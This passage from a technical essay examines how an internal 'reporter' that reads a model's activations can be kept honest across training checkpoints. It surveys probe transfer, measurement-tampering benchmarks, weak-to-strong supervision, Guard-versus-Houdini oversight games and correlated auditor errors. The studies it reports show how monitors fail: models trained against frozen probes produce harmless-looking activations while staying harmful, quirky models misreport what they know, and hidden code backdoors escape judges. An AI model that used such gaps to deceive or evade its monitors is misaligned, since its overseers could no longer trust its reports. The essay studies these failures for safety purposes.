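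Developers also can't search between saved checkpoints. They can train again from the last good checkpoint and save more often, although the new run may not repeat the old one exactly. Saving every checkpoint takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, so 1,024 copies need about 2 petabytes, and developers have to save more than the weights if they want to resume training.

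Noise is also a problem, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is right 95 percent of the time, all 10 are right only about 60 percent of the time, so developers would have to repeat some of them. A gradual change has no clear beginning, so the search finds only the point where the change crosses a threshold the developers chose.

Bisection works only for changes that the test can detect, so it can't find the moment when a reporter stopped being honest about things people can't label. Finding where a second mode appeared also doesn't make its translator any shorter.

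### When developers re-evaluate

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that developers typically planned evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. The triggers have since become less mechanical. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, has no compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks. It adds an analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those in the latest report, and within 30 days of deciding that the report should cover an internal model. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

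A calendar schedule is easy to follow, but how much models change between two reports depends on how fast the company develops them. Anthropic also has to use judgment to decide whether an internal model is in scope, whereas anyone with the training records could check whether compute had quadrupled.

Version 3.0 also weakened the commitment to pause. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy required safeguards for each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it is developing a highly capable model and clearly leads its competitors. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. ARC requires competitiveness for a similar reason.

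OpenAI has put more of its checks inside the training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also ask developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress.

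By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. OpenAI has also proposed that developers agree on successive limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and pass each one only after reaching a concrete safety milestone. OpenAI thinks the first milestone should concern how well people can monitor a model's behaviour.

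Of these practices, the one described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* comes closest to checking at every small step. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks signs of misaligned behaviour across training steps and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. It also uses fixed tests to track known faults from one model generation to the next, and describes some of these tests in the GPT-6.2 system cards, which are the models' safety documents. OpenAI accepts that evidence good enough for one generation may not be good enough for the next.

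Nearly all of these rules test behaviour or dangerous capabilities, and a model could pass such tests while an internal reporter misread it. OpenAI uses activation probes to flag suspicious activity inside a model, but its frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the probes because of how sensitive they are and go straight to review by another AI model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

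Outside assessors may come closer to testing models' internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements OpenAI signed with four independent organisations in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. No developer appears to have published a rule for refitting an internal reporter and testing its honesty at each checkpoint.

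## Updating the reporter and testing the update

At a new checkpoint, developers can keep the old reporter, adapt it, or train a new one from scratch. Keeping it takes almost no work, but an unchanged reporter misses anything the predictor now stores elsewhere.

A new reporter avoids that problem and doesn't inherit the old one's faults. Fresh probes that Duan trained on updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. But nothing ties a fresh reporter to the last trusted one, so training can select a human simulator just because it is shorter than an honest translator, which the chain was meant to prevent.

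Adapting the old reporter keeps that protection, provided the old reporter was honest. Developers can penalise changes to its weights or to its answers, but the second option has a serious flaw.

### Penalising disagreement preserves mistakes

Suppose developers collect questions that nobody can label and train the new reporter on

total loss = loss on labelled questions + μ × share of unlabelled questions on which *R*<sub>k+1</sub> and *R*<sub>k</sub> disagree,

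where each reporter reads its own predictor and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Say there are 1,000 unlabelled yes-or-no questions, and *R*<sub>k</sub> gets 50 of them wrong. Three candidates answer every labelled question correctly:

| New reporter | Disagreements with *R*<sub>k</sub> | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the old answers | 0 | 50 |
| Honest reporter | 50 | 0 |
| Human simulator | 190 | 200 |

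The simulator repeats 30 of the old mistakes, corrects 20 and makes 170 new ones. The penalty works against the simulator, which disagrees with the old reporter far more often than the honest reporter does. But the copy gets the lowest penalty, and changing μ doesn't help, because all three reporters have the same loss on the labelled questions.

Some of the 50 mistakes may be cases where *R*<sub>k</sub> misread its predictor. Others may be honest reports of things *M*<sub>k</sub> had wrong. If *M*<sub>k+1</sub> has since learned better, the penalty discourages the new reporter from giving the corrected answers, which are the reason for questioning the new predictor.

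A penalty on changes to the reporter's weights is less direct. If the old reporter has a correct rule for reading some fact, the same rule can give a new answer when the predictor's estimate of that fact changes. But a faulty rule also survives, because keeping it adds nothing to the penalty.

It seems better to use the old reporter's answers as a check than as a training target. People can investigate a sample of the cases where the old and adapted reporters disagree and find out which was right. Developers can also train a fresh reporter alongside the adapted one. If the fresh one catches staged thefts that the adapted one misses, the adapted one has probably inherited a fault.

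Adapting a probe doesn't always require labels. In *realignment*, developers run the same prompts through the old and new models and fit a matrix that maps each new activation as closely as possible to the old one. They then run the old probe on the converted activations. Duan found that this repaired all 111 cases that needed repair, though the standard was fairly lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half its lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70.

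Shire and Kim (2026) applied a stricter test in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each probe's threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm, so that it flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts. After one common type of realignment, the actual rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. Realignment also preserves the old probe's mistakes, and it may discard new knowledge because it converts everything into the terms of the old model, which didn't have that knowledge.

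### Probes and activation readers

Most reporters that researchers test today are linear probes. A linear probe multiplies the activations *x* by a list of weights *w* and adds a constant *b*, giving the score *w* · *x* + *b*. It can answer only the question it was trained on. Shire and Kim cite work by Kramár and colleagues that informed Google's use of probes against misuse in Gemini.

A more flexible kind of reporter is a second language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in words. In LatentQA (2024), Pan and colleagues trained a decoder to do this. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extended the idea with about a million training examples. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, and training adjusts a small set of added weights. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion, so retraining the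 smaller oracle at 100 checkpoints would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. *Activation Oracles* instead applied each oracle, without retraining, to fine-tuned versions of its original model.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a successor recipe that feeds the oracle activations from several layers and positions at once. It also points out that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text alone. An oracle that does this is close to a human simulator, because it uses only what a person could have read.

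Retraining an oracle on the new model isn't automatically safer than keeping the old one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained several oracles with the same data and procedure, varying only the model that supplied the activations. Some of those models had been fine-tuned to keep a secret word. The paper reports that the resulting oracles had blind spots for particular concepts.

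### Reporters along a real training run

Few experiments follow a reporter through successive checkpoints of one run, which is the case that matters for the chain. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, before it had answered. They then applied the probes unchanged to later checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. Their best probe was a small network that reads every layer:

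| Model | Probe trained at step | AUC at that step | AUC at the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 800,000 | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,400,000 | 0.771 | 0.778 |
| Apertus 8B | 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 |
| Apertus 8B | 1,670,000 | 0.751 | 0.761 |

These probes lasted well, but the score of another design, which adds trained weights to the model itself, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 between step 200,000 and the end of the OLMo run. How long a reporter lasts therefore depends on its design as well as on how much the model changes.

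Liu and colleagues call the link between hidden states and success "an *invariant property* of the model architecture", but two model families are thin evidence for that claim. Their own stress test shows one way the link can fail. They added noise to OLMo's weights until its average score on the questions fell from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe still ranked questions by difficulty nearly as well as before, but it predicted an average score of 0.46, well above the actual one. The experiment also provides little evidence about honesty, because the probes predict success, which anyone can check by letting the model answer.

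*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted probes to detect whether a statement is true at successive OLMo 3 checkpoints. With a million labels, the error for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released base model. The error for the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 0.177 to 0.072. Newly fitted reporters apparently improve as the model does, at least on statements people can label, though a million labels is a lot to collect.

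The most abrupt change seems to come when pretraining ends and developers first fine-tune the model on example answers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that a probe's accuracy on OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at that stage and then levelled off. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the direction its probes read turned by about 44 degrees between the base model and later versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and by about 34 degrees in the 32-billion-parameter one. Among the later versions, it turned by less than 4 degrees. A developer who schedules rechecks by compute could easily miss this change, because the first round of fine-tuning uses little compute compared with pretraining.

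The position where the reporter reads activations also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes trained on base models carried over to post-trained models fairly well at the words of the text, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, for at least one set of texts, even probes trained on the post-trained model decoded less at the answer position than probes on the base model had. If this holds more widely, a reporter should read activations from the scene, before the predictor starts forming an answer.

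### Updates to finished models

The other transfer experiments use finished models and their variants. The updates in these experiments resemble a step in the chain, but they are not small, measured gains in capability.

Tsatsos's results help explain how a probe can keep working after the direction it reads has changed. If two classes of prompt are separated along a direction 30 degrees from the old one, the old probe still captures cos 30°, or 87 percent, of the distance between them. Rotation alone would have left the probes on Tsatsos's distilled models with 82 to 86 percent of the separation, but they kept 88 to 98 percent. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy.

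*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a larger drop in probe performance after refusal training. Standard probes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about 0.08 to 0.10 in AUC. Probes that used how close each activation was to the activations from a fixed set of reference prompts lost less than 0.05 on average.

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so it can miss a rise in false alarms. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1 percent. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking stays the same, but the probe now flags 15 percent of harmless prompts. Among 16 public model updates, Shire and Kim found a case in which this rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main comparisons. Resetting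 the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed the false alarms without new labels.

Accurate reporting is harder if developers also use the reporter to train the predictor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) rewarded models for activations that a probe classified as harmless. When the probe was frozen, the models learned to produce such activations while their harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. When the researchers kept updating the probe on the same labelled examples, harmful behaviour fell substantially. Probes fitted from scratch afterwards still detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the AUC for the original models. This supports updating the reporter often, although the labels covered only behaviour that people could judge.

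### Tests where the truth is known

To test for honesty, developers need cases where they know the truth and the reporter has a reason to get it wrong. They can create such cases by training a model to misreport what it knows, as Mallen and colleagues did with "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that their linear probes could recover the correct answers from the activations even when the models gave wrong ones.

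In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. This is a good test because the answer is unambiguous, but a secret is easier to recover from a model that gives hints about it than from one that doesn't.

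*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest test to the SmartVault. In its main dataset, the vault is a short computer program. A protector and a robber each run some code, and three measurements then check for the diamond. One tests whether the hardest object in the vault is as hard as a diamond, so a robber can fool it by leaving a hard rock. The training data contain 5,000 easy cases, where the measurements are always right, and 20,000 hard ones, where the measurements show a diamond that is gone in 10 percent of cases. The detector never sees the true labels for the hard cases. Its score is its AUC for telling real diamonds from faked ones.

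| Dataset | What the detector has to find out | How the measurements can be wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | The code leaves a fake or rewrites the checks | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story meets its profit target | The AI forges bank records | The best technique was far from perfect |
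| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition | Unrelated edits leave the same traces | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on true labels |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is right | A wrong program passes its tests | No technique clearly improved on the baselines |

In the stories, probes trained only on the easy cases scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank forged successes above real ones. A reporter trained only on easy cases can therefore do worse than guessing on hard ones.

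*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a reason this can happen. It examines probes trained on data where the true answer is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give. That training doesn't determine which one the probe reads. If it reads the prescribed answer, it will be wrong wherever the two are opposites. The paper cites two groups whose truth probes scored 0.376 and 0.374, well below chance.

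Newer benchmarks test lying more directly. Liars' Bench includes models that lie because someone told them to, and probes trained on these instructed lies reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out examples of the same kind. MASK checks whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it stated earlier. Qwen3-14B scored only 0.47 for honesty on MASK before the probe training described above. MASK treats the earlier statement as the model's belief, so it can't test for knowledge that the model never states.

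### A pass rule

Developers need to decide what counts as passing before they see the results. A workable rule might be:

1. Reset the reporter's threshold on stored cases, then score the reporter on different ones.
2. On new labelled questions, require it to do about as well as the old reporter did on the old predictor.
3. Stage 300 thefts that the camera doesn't show, keep them out of training, and require the reporter to catch all of them.
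4. Give the same thefts to a baseline that sees only what a person would see, and discard any that it catches.
5. Have people investigate a sample of the disagreements with the old reporter, and fail the new one if it gave false answers where the predictor knew better.

A reporter that misses 1 percent of such thefts would still catch 300 in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). That may be an acceptable risk for one test, but under the chain, developers try again after a failure. If ten independent attempts each produce a reporter this bad, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. Developers should therefore count failed attempts and make the test harder after each one. They also need new thefts each time, or they will choose the reporter that happens to suit the old ones.

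Step 4 includes a baseline because the video may reveal a staged theft, in which case a human simulator could catch it too. Tsatsos ran a similar comparison with classifiers that were given only the words of a prompt. The probes beat these classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on one set of prompts, but by as little as 0.03 on another. A margin that small is weak evidence that a probe uses anything beyond the words.

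### Why staged thefts have to resemble real ones

A human simulator passes any test that people can judge from what they see, so staged thefts can catch it only because the developers know something a viewer doesn't. If the staged thefts end up in the training data, the reporter can learn to simulate a person who knows about the staging. It would then report a theft whenever a scene looks staged, but say the diamond is safe when a real thief hides a theft just as well.

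Something like this has already happened with deception probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) used examples in which the model was prompted to deceive, but in 29 to 41 percent of them it may have answered correctly anyway. The probes scored almost perfectly both on these examples and on the rest. They were detecting the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model followed it.

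Spontaneous lies may also look different inside the model from instructed ones. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous lies were 98 percent accurate on instructed lies at the best layers. Probes trained on instructions to lie did worse on spontaneous lies, with 87 percent accuracy at the best layer and 50 percent, which is chance, at two others. Part of the gap may arise because the second group of probes was trained on the prompt and tested on the response. Still, the chain requires training reporters on arranged cases in the hope that they will catch natural ones.

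Developers could check how closely staged cases resemble ordinary ones by training a classifier to tell them apart. Failure would be reassuring, but success would be hard to interpret, because most ordinary cases contain no theft and the classifier may only have learned to spot thefts. Developers could also check whether the model believes the case is a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an activation oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and repeats the question with the options reversed, since their order can affect the answer. But this relies on one reporter to validate the test of another.

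Even a good imitation may be too easy a test. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano proposes a small grid world with a diamond on a pressure plate, two cameras and a robber who wakes up after 200 steps. The reporter has to distinguish a diamond that stayed put from coloured rocks that someone pushed in front of the cameras. He expects ordinary training to solve this, because in such a simple world there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator. A reporter could therefore pass this test but fail on a predictor complex enough to make a human simulator easier to learn. Testers also cannot stage an attack that relies on a fact no human knows.

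## Auditing a stronger model with a weaker trusted one

Even when an attack relies on a fact that no human knows, an AI system slightly weaker than the one that found the attack might have learned the fact, or at least understand the attack when shown it. So the loop uses the last pair to pass, *M*<sub>k</sub> and *R*<sub>k</sub>, to audit the next pair on questions that people can't label.

Suppose the new predictor helps the vault's search find the transistor attack, and *R*<sub>k+1</sub> reports that the diamond is safe. The developers give the same plan to *M*<sub>k</sub>, let it predict the outcome, and ask *R*<sub>k</sub> the same question. If *R*<sub>k</sub> reports that the diamond is gone, they have reason to investigate, even though none of them understands the plan.

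This depends on two assumptions:

- Checking a plan is easier than producing it. *M*<sub>k</sub> has to be able to follow an attack that it couldn't have found.
- The verdict that cleared the auditor was sound. *R*<sub>k</sub> has to be honest about what *M*<sub>k</sub> knows, and on questions people can't label, only an even weaker auditor has checked that.

For many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 works. A plan for the vault is harder to check, because the auditor has to be sure that no part of it hides tampering. If *M*<sub>k</sub> can't model the trick with the transistors, it will predict an ordinary night, *R*<sub>k</sub> will honestly report that the diamond is safe, and the audit will fail. A small capability increment should make this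 rare, since *M*<sub>k</sub> can already model most of what *M*<sub>k+1</sub> does.

If *R*<sub>k</sub> is a human simulator, it will agree with another human simulator and disagree with an honest reporter, so the audit may lead the developers to reject the honest one.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The best-known experiments on weak models supervising strong ones tested training, not auditing. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured success by

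performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a test score and the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 70, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 percent of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10 percent.

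Burns and colleagues then tried smaller steps, passing the supervision through two models of intermediate size, each of which labelled the training data for the next. This helped substantially on chess, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. Their explanation is that smaller steps help only where students recover a smaller share of the gap as it widens, and chess was the only task where this happened.

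The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. Their rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. Burns and colleagues connect this copying to ARC's human simulator. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, and an extra training term that rewarded confidence in the student's own predictions reduced the copying further. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, this term raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

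These results may overstate how well the chain would work. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model will probably be good at predicting human behaviour, so it could imitate human supervisors more easily than the students in their experiments could imitate a small network. Those students had also learned from text that already contained people's good answers, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to bring out.

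Later work has shown how this can fail and how to improve it. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its own statistical framework, that training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels doesn't reliably recover the right answers, because the labels and the stronger model's original beliefs are both biased. In one of its experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

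Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, improved the labels by filtering them. They trained a small network to read the teacher's activations and estimate whether its answer was correct, then trained the student only on the answers with the highest estimates. They also built a chain of models on chess puzzles, from 0.6 billion parameters up to 14 billion, where each student taught the next:

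| How they trained the 14-billion-parameter model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly on the smallest model's answers | 38.1% |
| Through the chain | 39.1% |
| On the same number of correct answers | 40.0% |
| Directly on the smallest model's filtered answers | 44.1% |
| Directly on the 8-billion-parameter model's filtered answers | 46.1% |
| Through the chain, filtering at each step | 48.2% |

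The chain added one point without the filter and about four with it. This is encouraging because the filter is a simple kind of reporter that reads a model's activations to judge whether the model's output is right. But the filter needed some puzzles with known answers, and it worked less well on tasks with a different format.

The filter also tended to keep the easier puzzles. This does no harm in training, where the developers can discard puzzles that are difficult for the teacher. But an auditor also has to judge the difficult cases, where a hidden theft is most likely to be.

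### Success rates across a measured gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured oversight more directly, with games between a *Guard* and a *Houdini* that tries to get past it. They gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>),

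where *G* and *H* are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 percent of games.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by which answers people prefer. The capability gap is the difference in general rating between two models. A 400-point capability gap can correspond to a difference of more or less than 400 points in a particular game's ratings, depending on how much general ability helps each side.

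| Game | What the Houdini does | Which side gains more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues an assigned side, right or wrong, to a judge | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides among villagers while eliminating them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Adds a hidden fault to a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Guard | 9.4% |

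The last column is estimated from straight lines fitted to the ratings, using the most favourable number of oversight steps, not counted from games won. A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, so 51.7 percent is barely better than chance.

The figure for Backdoor Code is surprising because even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. The estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue indefinitely, so it may reflect that assumption more than how well oversight works. The game gives limited support to the idea that checking is easier than producing. Stronger models did better as Houdinis because more of their backdoors worked, but the working ones were no harder to spot.

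Engels and colleagues also calculated what happens in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the chances together. In the simplest version, general ability helps both sides equally, and the chance of success is the same at each of *n* steps:

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*D*/*n* − *L*)/400</sup>).

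*D* is the total gap in general ability. *L* is the Guard's lead in the game over a Houdini of the same general ability, so it measures how much easier checking is than evading. With made-up values of 1,200 for *D* and 800 for *L*, the formula gives:

| Number of steps | Chance of failure at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 75% |
| 7 | 2.6% | 83% |
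| 20 | 1.4% | 76% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 57% |

Going from one step to seven helps a lot, but going from seven to 50 undoes much of the gain. However small the steps are, a Guard with this lead still loses about 1 percent of games to a Houdini of equal ability, and every extra step adds a chance to lose. Engels and colleagues show that when the Guard's lead is very large, the best number of steps approaches *D* × ln(10)/400, which is 6.9 here.

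If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step appears best. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a range of gaps, and beyond that range one step was best again.

They tested only single steps, and they told the models to play the Houdini. They also warn that in practice one step may affect the next, and multiplying the chances would then give the wrong answer.

### How misses add up

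The same arithmetic applies to any chain of audits. Let *p* be the chance that a dishonest reporter appears at a given step and gets through the audit. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such miss in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>.

| Number of steps | Chance of a miss at each step | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 100, each half the size | 0.5% | 39% |
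| 100, each half the size | 0.25% | 22% |
| 200, each a quarter of the size | 0.5% | 63% |

A 1 percent risk of a miss at each step gives a 39 percent risk of at least one miss over 50 steps, and after 69 steps a miss is more likely than not. Making each step half as large doubles the number of audits, so if the risk per step only halves, the total stays about the same. If the risk per step falls to a quarter, the total drops to 22 percent. If it stops falling at 0.5 percent, dividing the steps further raises the total.

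Smaller steps help only if *p*, the risk of a miss at each step, falls faster than the step size. If *p* is proportional to the step size raised to a power *a*, the expected number of misses in the whole chain is proportional to the step size raised to *a* − 1, so smaller steps reduce it only when *a* is greater than 1.

Halving the capability step might cut the chance of a miss, *p*, by more than half. A miss requires a dishonest reporter to appear and the auditor to overlook it. If each has a 10 percent chance, *p* is 1 percent. If halving the step halves both chances, *p* falls to 5 percent of 5 percent, or 0.25 percent.

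ARC's counterexample is less favourable. The second prediction mode appears only once, whether the developers divide training into 50 steps or 100, so halving the size of each step halves the chance that the mode appears during it. But the second translator takes as many bits as before, and the new mode may be just as hard for the old predictor to understand. If it is, the auditor's chance of overlooking the problem stays at 10 percent and *p* falls only to 0.5 percent. With twice as many steps, the total does not change.

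Some risks may hardly shrink when the predictor changes less between audits, because they can arise at every audit. The auditor may be faulty, people may mislabel test questions, or a bad reporter may answer correctly about the staged thefts by luck.

Proving that the risk is low enough would also be difficult. The chance of any miss over 50 steps stays below 5 percent only if *p* is about 0.1 percent or less. Developers who can't assume that dishonest reporters are rare would need an auditor that overlooks at most one in 1,000 of them. To show that with 95 percent confidence, they would have to build about 3,000 dishonest reporters and see the auditor catch every one. Building a realistic dishonest reporter takes far more work than staging a theft.

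### Auditors that make the same mistakes

Small steps have another drawback. Two neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so they will probably make many of the same mistakes. A smaller gap helps the auditor follow the new predictor, but it may also make the auditor less likely to detect the predictor's mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are by

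(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For example, two models that each get 90 percent of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82 percent if their errors were independent, because both would be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult questions. The judges had no answer key, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent.

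Similarity seems to limit training as well as judging. In weak-to-strong experiments with 12 pairs of models, students gained less when they resembled their supervisors. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers there, to keep shared training from distorting the result. Successive checkpoints in a chain share nearly all their training, so their mistakes are probably even more alike. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests, though, and Goel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the bias.

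An obvious remedy is to use several auditors. If two independent auditors each overlook 10 percent of faults, together they overlook 1 percent. The gain is smaller if their errors are correlated. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *c*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item in the whole set. At that correlation, the two auditors above would both miss about 4.5 percent of faults instead of 1 percent. Adding more auditors of the same sort can't fix this, since by the formula even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6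 independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21, so their ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the errors of decision models, another kind of judge, also correlated with those of language models. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating the shared errors from a small set of trusted examples. Developers could do this for an auditor too, but only with faults that people can recognise.

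### Whether later audits catch earlier misses

Correlated errors can lower the 39 percent figure. Suppose one chain in 100 has a miss at every step and the other 99 have none. The average risk at each step is still 1 percent, but only 1 percent of chains contain a miss. However, no later audit will correct the errors in the chain that fails.

If audits are independent, a missed fault might not last long. Suppose a dishonest reporter passes the audit at step 10, and each later audit has a 20 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of the next ten audits exposes it is 89 percent (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). If half of all such faults lie in a blind spot that every auditor shares, the chance falls to about 45 percent.

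Even 20 percent may be too hopeful, because the dishonest reporter is now part of the trusted pair that audits step 11, and its successor audits step 12. Developers should therefore keep some older pairs as additional auditors. A pair from step 5 can't have inherited a fault that began at step 10, but it will correctly interpret fewer of the newest predictor's plans because the capability gap is larger.

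A newer model could also audit an older one. A stronger auditor should notice more, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same one. The effect was largest when both models came from the same company or family, as all models in a chain do.

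### Earlier Claude models as auditors

Anthropic has used something close to this arrangement to test its Claude models. In its automated behavioural audit, an investigator model puts the new model through many simulated situations, and a judge model scores the results. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had always given these roles to a less restricted version of the previous frontier model, so that no model graded itself.

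Anthropic audited Mythos Preview with both the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. The two auditors' results showed consistent trends, and Anthropic found no sign that the new model favoured itself. This is some evidence that a weaker auditor can produce much the same results as a stronger one. But both auditors come from the same company and probably share much of their training, so they could also agree because they overlook the same things.

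*Section 4b*, another summary of the card, describes a separate test of whether Claude models score a transcript more generously when told that Claude wrote it. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did so by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias. Because the test changes only what the judge is told about the author, it can't detect the problem that Goel and colleagues found, where a judge accepts a mistake because it would have made the same one.

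The audits sometimes give unfavourable results for a new model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though better than Mythos 5.

Anthropic has also asked one model to check what its staff wrote about another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how Mythos 5 reviewed a near-final draft of the card's alignment section. Mythos 5 could search many of the company's internal discussions and send out other AI agents to look into particular points. It judged the draft honest but flagged two main shortfalls:

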